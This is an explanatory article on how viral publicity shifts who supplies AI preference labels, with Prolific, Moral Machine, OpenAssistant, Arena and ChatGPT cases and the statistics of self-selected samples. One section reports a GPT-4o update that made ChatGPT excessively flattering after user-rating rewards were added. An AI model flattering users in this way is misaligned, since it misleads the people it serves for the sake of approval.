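# How sudden publicity changes who supplies human preference data for AI

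## What preference data are and why the mix of participants matters

Preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two or more AI answers is better. Developers use them to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the operators of ranking sites use them to order models from best to worst. Each recorded judgment is a preference label. The people who supply labels or votes to a dataset in a given period are its annotator pool.

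Almost everyone who supplies preference data does so by choice. Some want the pay, some are curious about a new model, and some were already using a chatbot and answered a question that appeared. A viral video or news story can therefore change who takes part within days. When the mix of participants changes, the average preference can change too, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### From a choice to a trained model

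In the simplest case, a person reads a prompt (the request typed to the model) and two answers, then picks one, but developers vary this procedure. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six families of AI models to find out how each was made. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The developers then split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave up to 36 comparisons. In the same year as InstructGPT, Anthropic's annotators chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and continued with the one they preferred. They also rated how strongly they preferred it, but Anthropic used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

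Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an answer can win a comparison without being correct, because it only has to be preferred to the alternative shown.

The labels then train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins and losses into a score for each competitor. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

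P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

To fit the reward model, the training program computes a penalty for each label, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below. The program adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty over many thousands of labels as small as it can.

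When many people judge the same pair of answers and a share p of them choose A, the best-fitting gap r_A − r_B is close to log(p / (1 − p)). The formula has a score for each answer but no term for the person judging, so the fitted gap reflects only p. A pool split into two firm camps therefore produces the same scores as a pool in which everybody wavers, as long as p is the same.

In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers now skip the separate reward model and fit the chatbot directly to the labels, a method called direct preference optimization, but they still depend on the same comparisons. In Lambert's account, this stage largely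 changes style, meaning tone, format and other things people find hard to put into words, and a preference for wordy answers is among the biases that can pass from the labels into the finished product. A participant pool's preference for long or short answers is therefore a realistic concern.

Public rankings use the same formula, except that r is the score of a whole model instead of a single answer. Each vote counts as a win for one model over another. Fitting the formula to the votes gives each model a score, and the ranking sorts models by score. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is the best-known site that ranks models this way. A visitor types a prompt, compares the answers of two models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

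### Where the labels come from, and who decides who takes part

Much of the training data comes from professional labellers under contract. In a typical purchase, according to Lambert, the developer and a data vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with a smaller contract costing about half a million dollars. The developer decides what the labellers should look for, but the vendor mostly chooses the labellers, subject to any screening the developer requires. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened fairly tightly, favouring candidates who agreed with its own researchers about sensitive content and about which answers were better.

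Crowd platforms give workers more choice over which tasks they do. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people sign up and choose from the available tasks, while the developer sets entry requirements. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic's early team hired mainly US-based workers with the platform's "master" qualification and selected the most prolific. The team did not filter workers by how much they agreed with anyone, partly because it hoped to get more diverse data.

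Voting sites and volunteer projects such as OpenAssistant, an effort to build an open chatbot, accept almost anyone who wants to take part, so their participants are self-selected.

When a company collects feedback inside a product, it chooses which users to ask, and those users choose whether to answer. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a ChatGPT screen with two responses and a prompt to choose the better one. They presume that the user's choice helps train a future reward model, which is likely, though a company may also use such choices only to compare two versions of its product. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect a rating of one response rather than a comparison of two.

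In public-input exercises, by contrast, the organiser decides whom to invite. In one, Anthropic drew on about 1,000 US adults to write a set of principles for a model. This exercise produced a list of rules, not preference labels. Chalkidis found no sign that the large developers had made such exercises part of their normal process.

Publicity can affect all of these sources, but not equally. When it brings a surge of people to a voting site, their votes enter the data the same day, whereas a vendor screens new applicants before they can contribute.

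### What developers disclose about their annotators

The most detailed descriptions of the people who supply preference data are old. OpenAI reported hiring about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. According to Chalkidis's summary, 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's workers from the same period were all in the United States. About 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. The two groups differ considerably, and neither closely resembles the world's chatbot users.

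After that, less information is available. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 model and described reading and writing tests for annotators, but gave neither their number nor their backgrounds. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these include preference labelling. Chalkidis found nothing further on who the labellers are for GPT-4 and its successors. Secrecy may explain part of this. He suggests that another part is that developers now rely more on AI systems to do the judging. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

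Recent official documents confirm that the human work continues but give few details about it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the technical report that accompanies the model, has a section on crowd workers. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies, Anthropic writes that it works with data platforms whose workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that it expects fair pay and safe workplaces. The passage does not give the number of workers, their countries or their ages.

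European law has not filled the gap. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that the company may train on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to opt-outs, and that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks. It does not state how many people did that work or where they live. This is not very surprising, because the summaries have another purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as the example of those they should help.

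*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an outside assessment by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), also found limited disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which replaced more than half of its indicators and made others stricter. The 2025 scores for disclosing how a company acquires its data averaged 31%, with Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. IBM scored 100%, which suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. The index's entry for OpenAI's o3 model, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, lists the sources of human-made data, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections as "Not disclosed".

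A company could get full marks without revealing an influx of new participants. To earn the point on data workers, it must state their pay, the countries that hold at least a quarter of them, and their protections, but not their ages, when they joined or how they heard about the work. Outsiders also have little access to the labels themselves. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons from its early project, but according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind them. Anyone who wants to study sudden publicity from outside has to rely on voting sites, a few open datasets and the longer experience of survey research.

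### Samples, populations and an influx

In survey research, the target population is the group whose preferences the data are meant to represent. For a chatbot, this could be its current users, its future users or the adults of a country, and developers seldom say which. OpenAI's InstructGPT team was more open than most and wrote that its model followed the "stated preferences of a specific group of people" rather than human values in general.

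Researchers can calculate how far a sample's average is likely to be from the target population's average if every member of that population had a known chance of selection, but preference data almost never meet that condition. They come from convenience samples, made up of people who volunteered or were easy to reach. These samples are prone to self-selection, which means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, for reasons that may be linked to their answers. Someone who enjoys trying out chatbots is more likely to visit a voting site, and may well prefer different answers from someone who finds chatbots tiresome.

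An influx is a sudden wave of new participants caused by outside attention. In 2021, for example, a TikTok video sent many new people to Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. An influx can change who answers, how carefully they answer, and which prompts they submit, and each of these changes affects the results differently.

Suppose 30% of people over 30 and 60% of people under 30 prefer the longer of two answers. The share of all labels that favor the longer answer is the average of these two figures, weighted by each group's share of the labels, so it changes when the mix of participants changes.

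| | Equal groups | After a popular video |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from people under 30 | 50% | 75% |
| Contribution of people over 30 | 0.50 × 30 = 15 | 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 |
| Contribution of people under 30 | 0.50 × 60 = 30 | 0.75 × 60 = 45 |
| Pool prefers the longer answer | 45% | 52.5% |
| Score gap, longer minus shorter | −0.20 | +0.10 |

The majority has flipped even though no one has changed their opinion. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a different mix of people. The last row follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Training against the reward would nudge the chatbot slightly towards the shorter answer before the video and slightly towards the longer one after it.

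In this example, the majority preference changes once people under 30 supply more than two thirds of the labels. If the pool starts with 1,000 people, half of them under 30, and everyone gives one label, adding 500 newcomers under 30 brings support for the response younger people prefer to exactly 50%. Adding 1,000 brings it to 52.5%. Fewer newcomers are needed if they each label more pairs than the existing participants.

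The 45% figure is right, and 52.5% wrong, only if the target population is evenly split between people under 30 and everyone else. If three quarters of the people who will use the chatbot are under 30, the old pool was misleading and the video happened to correct it. The example also assumes that young people who arrive through a video have the same tastes as the young people who were there before. They may not, because the video's audience is self-selected too.

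A fall in care affects the data differently. If newcomers click at random to collect a fee, on a site that shuffles which answer appears on the left, they will choose the longer answer half the time. If they supply half of all labels, and the other participants choose the longer answer 45% of the time, the overall share rises to 47.5%. More random clicking would move that share closer to 50% but never past it, so it can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it. However, hurried people do not always click at random. Someone who skims and takes length as a sign of effort will repeatedly pick the longer answer, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a real preference.

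The mix of participants affects which prompts are used, because the people who judge responses often write the prompts too. Annotators for Llama 2 and for Anthropic's early models did so, as do visitors to Arena. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on programming questions and 40% of votes on casual conversation, and these rates are the same for young and old participants. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the models tie. If newcomers raise the share of casual conversation to 80% of prompts, A wins only 44% of votes and falls behind B in the ranking, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

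In the InstructGPT project, the people who wrote the prompts were largely separate from the people who judged the answers. According to Chalkidis, about 41,000 of its comparison prompts came from OpenAI's customers and about 10,000 from the labellers. A wave of new customers would have changed the prompts but not the judges. On a voting site, a wave of new users changes both at once, and the two effects can't be separated using vote shares alone.

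## Documented cases of a sudden influx

The best-documented influx was to Prolific, a survey platform, after a TikTok video in July 2021. Prolific published figures on its participants from before and after the video, and no operator of an AI preference dataset seems to have released anything as clear. The later cases are more closely related to AI, but less is known about who the new participants were.

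### Prolific, July 2021

Researchers post paid studies on Prolific, and members choose which ones to take. On 23 July 2021 Sarah Frank, a recent Florida high school graduate, posted a 56-second TikTok video recommending the site as a side hustle. It drew 4.1 million views in a month, according to The Verge (opening reprinted by MyJoyOnline). *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021), Prolific's own account, reports about 30,000 new sign-ups, heavily skewed towards women in their twenties.

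Before the TikTok video, women gave about half of the responses on Prolific. Futurism quotes co-founder Phelim Bradley as telling The Verge that the surge pushed this "as high as 75 percent for a few days" and that the figure had since fallen to about 60%. Some studies were far more skewed than the average. Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021) reports that one researcher found that 91% of participants were women.

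These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much of the data newcomers supplied, assuming established members were still evenly split between men and women. For women's share to reach 75%, newcomers must have given half of all responses if they were all women, or about 63% if 90% of them were. So for a few days, people who had only just joined probably supplied at least half of the platform's data. Even with women's share at 60%, newcomers would have supplied between a fifth and a quarter of it.

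Researchers noticed the imbalance before anyone could explain it. On 12 August, nearly three weeks after the video, the psychologist Hannah Schacter suggested on Twitter that it might be the cause, though she said the idea "may be far-fetched". Prolific gave its account on 24 August.

The Verge's article opened by reporting that thousands of studies were throwing out weeks of data, but Bradley told the publication that the video had disrupted about 4,600 studies, roughly a third of those active during the surge, and that researchers should be able to salvage the vast majority. Bradley had a commercial reason to be reassuring, but the claim is plausible because a researcher who knows each participant's sex and age can often recruit more men or reweight the answers. Nobody has counted how many of these studies reached a different conclusion because of the disruption.

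Researchers could already restrict a Prolific study to particular groups, and Prolific offered representative samples as a separate feature, so The Verge slightly overstated the problem when it reported that the company had no screening tools to guarantee representative samples. But as Charalambides explains, Prolific had never balanced samples by default, except to protect data quality. Researchers who applied no filters had been getting a reasonable mix of men and women because the pool happened to contain one, and many had come to expect it.

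Prolific responded in several ways:

- It credited platform fees to researchers whose studies since 24 July had fewer than 25% men. Studies that had used a custom list of participants or certain filters did not qualify.
- It temporarily made representative samples free. These matched the population of the UK or the US, and researchers could not combine them with other filters.
- It added a temporary filter by join date, so that a study could admit only people who had joined before the surge.
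- It promised easier balancing by characteristics such as gender, and closer monitoring of sign-ups.

The 25% threshold favoured Prolific. Researchers got nothing back for a study that would have had 50% men in June and ended up with 30% in August. The join-date filter dealt with the problem more directly, but Charalambides warned that it could affect how naive the participants were. Long-standing members have taken many studies and may recognise a standard experiment. The same warning applied to requiring a minimum number of past submissions. A minimum of 20 roughly restored the mid-July pool, but it would also have excluded earlier members who rarely took part.

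Prolific measured only the mix of participants. Its charts show age and gender before and after 24 July, but not whether the new women in their twenties answered differently or less carefully than those who were already members. The effect on any one study depends on how differently men and women answer its questions. If their answers differ by 20 percentage points, a move from 50% to 75% women shifts the average by five points.

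These cases all come from survey research. AI data vendors recruit from the same market for online side work, so a similar video could easily affect them. Outsiders would probably not find out, because developers disclose so little about their annotators.

### Moral Machine, 2016–2018

The creators of Moral Machine wanted a sudden influx, whereas Prolific's was accidental. Visitors to their website, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judged whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot avoid a crash. Each visitor saw two outcomes and clicked on the preferable one. The resulting record is similar in form to a preference label, though the choice is between accidents rather than AI answers.

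Awad and Dsouza write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the designers modelled the Moral Machine site on personality quizzes and built it to encourage sharing. After 13 dilemmas, visitors saw a summary of their choices beside the average of everyone else's, which they could post to social media. The site went online on 23 June 2016 as a companion to a paper in the journal *Science* and crashed within thirty minutes. The largest influx of visitors came in early October, when the site spent two extended spells on the front page of Reddit. More visitors came from news coverage, Japanese Twitter, the Russian network VK, and livestreamers and YouTubers such as Jacksepticeye, who played through the dilemmas for large audiences.

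*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. That is about 17 decisions per person, or not much more than one session each.

A wave of newcomers could not change the questions, because the software generated them. In each session one dilemma was completely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The software also randomised whether the car had to swerve, whether passengers or only pedestrians were at risk, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This is an advantage over a voting site where visitors write their own prompts, but it does not settle the question of who answered.

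The team located visitors by their internet address, so it knew the country of nearly everyone. For anything else it relied on an optional survey about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. About a fifth of participants (492,921 people) filled it in. The team added the survey after launch. Awad and colleagues date it to October 2016, while Awad and Dsouza recall adding it shortly after translating the site, around the end of that year.

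| Wave | Country | Age, gender and other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, June 2016 | Known | Unknown |
| Reddit, early October 2016 | Known | Unknown for most or all visitors, depending on the survey's start date |
| Waves after the survey began | Known | Known only for those who chose to answer |

The launch wave therefore can't be reweighted by age or gender, and the same is probably true of most of the Reddit wave, which was the largest. The later waves have a different weakness, because the people who answered the survey had selected themselves twice, by visiting and by agreeing to answer questions about themselves.

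For these questions, a lopsided gender mix looks like a minor problem. Among those who answered, none of the six traits reversed a preference. For example, men and women both leaned towards sparing female characters, though women leaned further. Awad and colleagues put this difference at 0.06, and every other such difference below 0.1. They label the figure as percentage points, but it may be a fraction of the full probability scale, which would make the difference six points. Even then, a 25-point swing in the gender balance, as large as Prolific's, would move the average by only 1.5 points.

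The mix of countries is a more serious problem. In the group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker than elsewhere. In the group made up of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, that preference was much stronger, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker. A burst of traffic from Japanese Twitter would therefore lower the worldwide average preference for saving the young, while a popular Brazilian video would raise it. Awad and colleagues avoid this in their cultural comparisons by estimating each country separately, provided it had at least 100 respondents. Those countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so some national estimates are much less precise than others.

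The team also tried post-stratification, which weights groups in a sample so that their shares match the target population. Awad and colleagues report the analysis in the paper's supplement and consider it a good sign for the data's reliability. They add that countries culturally closer to the United States on the World Values Survey also gave Moral Machine answers more similar to those from the United States, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation is better evidence for differences between countries than for the averages within them. If visitors in every country skew towards the same kind of person, the ordering of countries can be right even when every national average is wrong.

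"The Moral Machine experiment" acknowledges that its sample was self-selected. It warns policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what societies want, but suggests that the sample is arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. That comparison changes the target population from whole societies to a group that resembles the participants. This may be reasonable for a carmaker interested in early buyers, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know what its citizens think.

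Some newcomers may also have arrived with opinions they had just picked up. Awad and Dsouza describe Reddit users sharing rules in the comments, including one who insisted that the car should never change track, and YouTubers struggling aloud to find a rule that fitted every scenario. Someone who saw these discussions and then visited the site might have copied a rule. That would change people's answers, as well as any change in who was answering. The main results pool all the waves, so they don't show how large this effect was.

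### OpenAssistant, 2023

OpenAssistant used the newcomers' judgments to train chatbots. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and assistant replies, rated messages and ranked competing replies. The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. The resulting dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 8,576 synthetic ones. The team used the rankings to train reward models.

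English and Spanish dominate the dataset. English was to be expected, since the project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source programmers. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. In their acknowledgements, they write in Spanish to thank one of these figures, Carlos Santana, who explains AI on the YouTube channel Dot CSV, for promoting the platform on a large scale.

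The explanation is convincing, but the paper doesn't report sign-ups before and after the promotion or the weekly share of Spanish messages. The dataset could fill part of this gap because it records each message's collection time and language. A daily count should show when the number of Spanish messages rose sharply and whether it stayed high.

This influx probably affected the labels differently than the TikTok video did. Volunteers ranked replies to the same prompt, and the guidelines told them to keep to the language of the conversation. Spanish speakers would mostly have judged Spanish replies, and so would not have outvoted English speakers on English ones. The influx would instead have added a large block of Spanish comparisons to the combined dataset. A reward model trained on all the data would then learn more from Spanish speakers' tastes, including their tastes in such things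 as tone and length, which carry over between languages. Kilcher and colleagues did not train one model with the Spanish data and one without, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Within a language, the way the project merged rankings could have magnified a change in the pool. Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the team combined their rankings with Tideman's method, a voting rule that counts how many people put each reply above each other reply and gives priority to the clearest results. With only two replies, this is a majority vote. In the earlier example, a popular video raises support for the longer answer from 45% to 52.5% of the pool. If three people drawn at random judge each pair, the longer answer wins 42.5% of the time before the video and 53.7% after it. A 7.5-point shift in the pool's opinion therefore shifts the merged labels by about 11 points.

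Most of the project's defences were against spam and sabotage. Volunteers flagged bad messages, and moderators could delete everything a user had written. A "Trollboard" ranked users by the complaints and down-votes they had received. The team banned people who pasted in text from ChatGPT. The guidelines also told volunteers not to rank replies by length or personal belief, which might have reduced differences in taste among volunteers who read the guidelines.

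Writing prompts was the most popular task, so a lottery controlled the number of new prompts. At release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were single prompts still waiting in the draw. The lottery stopped newcomers from overloading the system with half-finished conversations, but it would not have preserved the old mix of topics, because a group that writes half the prompts will write about half of those drawn at random.

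Information about the volunteers comes from a survey that the team announced on Discord, the chat service where the community met. It drew 270 answers, about 2% of the number of volunteers. Of these respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the method favoured people who used Discord and were active at the time, yet they state the 89.1% as a fact about "the annotators" when they discuss the dataset's limitations. The figure may well be roughly right, but the survey may have missed people who came for an afternoon because of a Spanish video and never joined an English-speaking chat server. It has no separate figures for them.

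A small number of very active users contributed a large part of OpenAssistant's data. Volunteers completed about 46 tasks each on average, but a typical volunteer must have done far fewer. The points and leaderboards meant to motivate volunteers probably widened this gap. A sudden influx can therefore bring in thousands of people who contribute less in total than a few dozen enthusiasts who stay, so the number of sign-ups alone is a misleading measure of OpenAssistant's influx.

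### Nano-banana on Arena, August 2025

In early August 2025, Google entered an unreleased image model on Arena, then called LMArena, under the codename "nano-banana". A product manager had made up the name from two of her nicknames (Marini, 2026, *How Nano Banana got its name*). The model could edit a photograph while keeping a person recognisable, and for weeks people on social media shared its pictures and guessed who had made it.

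People who wanted to try nano-banana had to go to LMArena's voting site. Business Insider's *The battle of the LLMs* (2025), based on an interview with LMArena's technology chief, Wei-Lin Chiang, reports that traffic rose tenfold that August and that the site had more than 3 million monthly users afterwards. According to LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?*, the model brought in over 5 million votes during the few weeks of testing before its release, more than 2.5 million of them for nano-banana itself. By comparison, the whole site had logged a little over 3 million comparisons in its first two years, up to April 2025, according to Contrary Research.

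Traffic stayed above its old level instead of falling back as it would after an ordinary news story. In January 2026 LMArena said its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year and had cast 50 million votes since the previous May. The company reported over 5 million monthly users in 150 countries in a press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. It's hard to say how much of this growth began with nano-banana, but waiting for the old pool of voters to return would not have worked.

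Nano-banana finished first for image editing with a lead of 171 points, the largest in the site's history. On the site's Elo scale, a model with that lead beats the runner-up in about 73% of votes, setting ties aside. The lead corresponds to a gap of roughly one point in the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier.

Google's model may well have deserved that big lead. But many of nano-banana's voters came because they had seen and admired its pictures, so their reason for taking part was closely tied to how they were likely to vote. Frank's viewers, by contrast, joined Prolific for the money, which had nothing to do with most of the questions they answered there.

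LMArena hid the models' names until after each vote, which should have limited voting out of loyalty to a model. But people who had been looking at a model's pictures all week could still have recognized its style, and voters could choose carelessly just to find out which model they had been given. Newcomers will also have brought their own prompts, many of them probably imitating edits they had seen online. If those were the edits nano-banana did best, its score would rise even if every vote were sincere.

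The pooled score can't separate these possibilities. Suppose newcomers cast 80% of the votes between nano-banana and the runner-up and chose nano-banana 78% of the time, while established voters chose it only 52% of the time. The combined figure would be about 73%, the same as if both groups had chosen it 73% of the time. LMArena wrote that the model's first place became clear as the data "started to converge and stabilize", but with millions of votes the score was bound to settle whichever possibility was true.

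LMArena has published very little about who these people were. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, discussed the site's users in an interview recorded at a conference in late 2025. According to the episode summary, Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, 25% of them do software for a living, but there is no matching figure from July to compare this with. A large analysis of the site's votes, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), cautions that later arrivals may differ from earlier ones and that the site's records identify a device or network, not a person.

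The organisers treated the surge as a success, which it was for a site that depends on volunteers. Chiang told Business Insider that he wanted the platform to stay "open and accessible to anyone". In its announcement, LMArena did not mention a separate score for established voters or an adjustment for the new ones. The site introduced sign-in and a saved history, mainly to keep people coming back, and half of its users were logged in by the end of the year. These accounts would make it much easier to follow a group of newcomers in the next surge.

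### Feedback buttons in ChatGPT

Arena's visitors know that they are voting, but people who press thumbs-up in a chatbot may not, and their clicks can still be used in training. OpenAI was unusually open about this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), after an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked helpful when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before release, the update had done well in standard tests and a small trial with users, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

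The episode shows that clicks from ordinary users can help push a major product in a bad direction, but it is not evidence that an influx of new users did so. OpenAI's account does not describe who gave the ratings, and longtime ChatGPT users may like flattery just as much as newcomers do. The timing is only suggestive. ChatGPT's new image generator had gone viral four weeks before the update, and on 31 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the product had added a million users in an hour. Nobody outside the company knows whether those people's ratings entered the new signal, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of ratings from new and old users.

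Longer-term change in ChatGPT's users is better documented. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a study of OpenAI's own records by economists and OpenAI staff, found that in the first months after the launch in late 2022, about 80% of users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By the middle of 2025, slightly more than half had typically feminine ones. Growth had also been faster in poorer countries. Thumbs-up rates from early 2023 and from 2025 therefore come from quite different groups of people.

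In the same study, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from about half to more than 70% in a year. The researchers tracked groups of people who had joined at the same time and found that most of the change came from existing users turning to ChatGPT more for private matters, rather than from newcomers. The study measured what people typed, not which answers they preferred, so it does not show whether ratings changed in the same way.

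## Why a larger sample can be a worse one

Millions of votes were enough to estimate nano-banana's score on Arena precisely, but they didn't correct for who was voting. If an influx of new voters widens the difference in taste between people who vote and people who don't, the larger dataset can be less accurate than the old one, even though its margin of error is smaller.

### Meng's formula

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how far a sample average falls from the average of the target population:

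error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a population prefers answer A to answer B. The error is the share in the sample minus the share in the population. The other symbols have these meanings:

- ρ is the correlation, across everyone in the target population, between taking part and preferring A. It is positive if people who prefer A are more likely to take part, and zero if taste has no bearing on who takes part.
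- f is the share of the population that took part. The middle term is about 10 when f is 1%, exactly 7 when f is 2%, and zero when everybody takes part.
- σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much people disagree. For a choice between two answers it peaks at 0.5, when the population splits evenly.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully. R is 1 for a person who takes part and 0 for one who stays away, and G is 1 for a person who prefers A and 0 for one who prefers B. The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, here √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for G. Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives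 the middle term.

Random selection works by keeping ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N in a population of N people, or about 0.0003 for 10 million people. When people select themselves, nothing keeps ρ that small.

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data in hand. A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of σ²/m, ignoring a small correction for large samples. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives

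ρ² × (1 − f)/f × σ² = σ²/m, so m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

The spread of answers cancels out, leaving the share of the population that took part and the correlation. Survey researchers also use "effective sample size" for the precision that remains after weighting people unequally. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* that this older measure ignores selection bias.

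### An influx in a population of 10 million

Suppose a voting site has a target population of 10 million people, evenly split between A and B. At first 100,000 of them vote, and the correlation between voting and preference is 0.002. Then a video doubles the number of voters and raises the correlation to 0.01.

| | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of the population voting | 1% | 2% |
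| Correlation between voting and preferring A | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Recorded support for A (truth: 50%) | 51% | 53.5% |
| Usual 95% margin of error | ±0.3 points | ±0.2 points |
| Effective sample size | about 2,500 | about 200 |

The site has twice as many voters but less than a tenth of the information. Both margins of error are too narrow to include the true value, but the second is narrower and its estimate is further from that value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

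The newcomers in this example move the total from 51% to 53.5% by choosing A only 56% of the time, which isn't an unusual preference. An influx can also make the total more accurate, as it would have here if the newcomers had chosen A between 47% and 51% of the time.

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible because people are used to correlations that can reach 1. But when only 2% of an evenly split population votes, the correlation can't exceed about 0.14, even if every voter prefers A. Participation rates are easier to understand. In the second column, 2.14% of the people who prefer A voted, against 1.86% of those who prefer B, so people who prefer A were 15% more likely to vote.

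This way of putting it also shows why collecting more votes doesn't help. If people who prefer A are always 15% more likely to vote, A's recorded share will be about 53.5% whether 20,000 people vote or 200,000. For an evenly split population and a sample that covers a small part of it, the formula gives the following:

| How much more likely A's supporters are to take part | Recorded support for A | Effective sample size |
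|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.5% | about 10,000 |
| 5% | 51.2% | about 1,700 |
| 10% | 52.4% | about 440 |
| 25% | 55.6% | about 80 |
| 50% | 60% | 25 |
| Twice as likely | 66.7% | 9 |

An operator can't calculate the correlation from the votes, because the data include only people who voted. As Meng notes, anyone who could calculate it would also know the error and could subtract it. The operator can still test plausible values. If a result would reverse when one camp is 10% more likely to vote, a large vote count is no reason to trust it.

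Whether this is a problem also depends on the target population. It matters when someone uses the votes to predict what a chatbot's future users will like, but not when the operator only wants to know what this year's visitors think, since nearly all of them have voted. Where people supply different numbers of labels, as on OpenAssistant, the relevant correlation is between a person's taste and the number of labels they give.

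### What happens with real data

Measuring the correlation for a real preference dataset would require knowing what the whole target population prefers, and no official body collects that information. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) avoided this problem by treating an existing dataset as if it were the whole population, so they knew the true averages. They used 68,371 responses from PRISM, in which people talked to AI models and rated each response from 1 to 100. They then drew samples in which a response the user had chosen was about half as likely to appear as one the user had rejected.

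Chosen responses averaged a rating of 81.7 and rejected ones 54.1, so these samples made the models look worse than they were. When the sample held 5% of the ratings, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion had a magnitude of about 0.03. By Meng's formula, those roughly 3,400 ratings were only as informative as about 60 random ones. Larger samples had much the same bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Filling the gaps with an AI judge would have helped little, because the judge scored chosen responses only about 5 points above rejected ones, while people scored them about 28 points higher. This evidence comes from ratings of AI responses, but the researchers imposed the selection themselves, and they selected responses rather than people.

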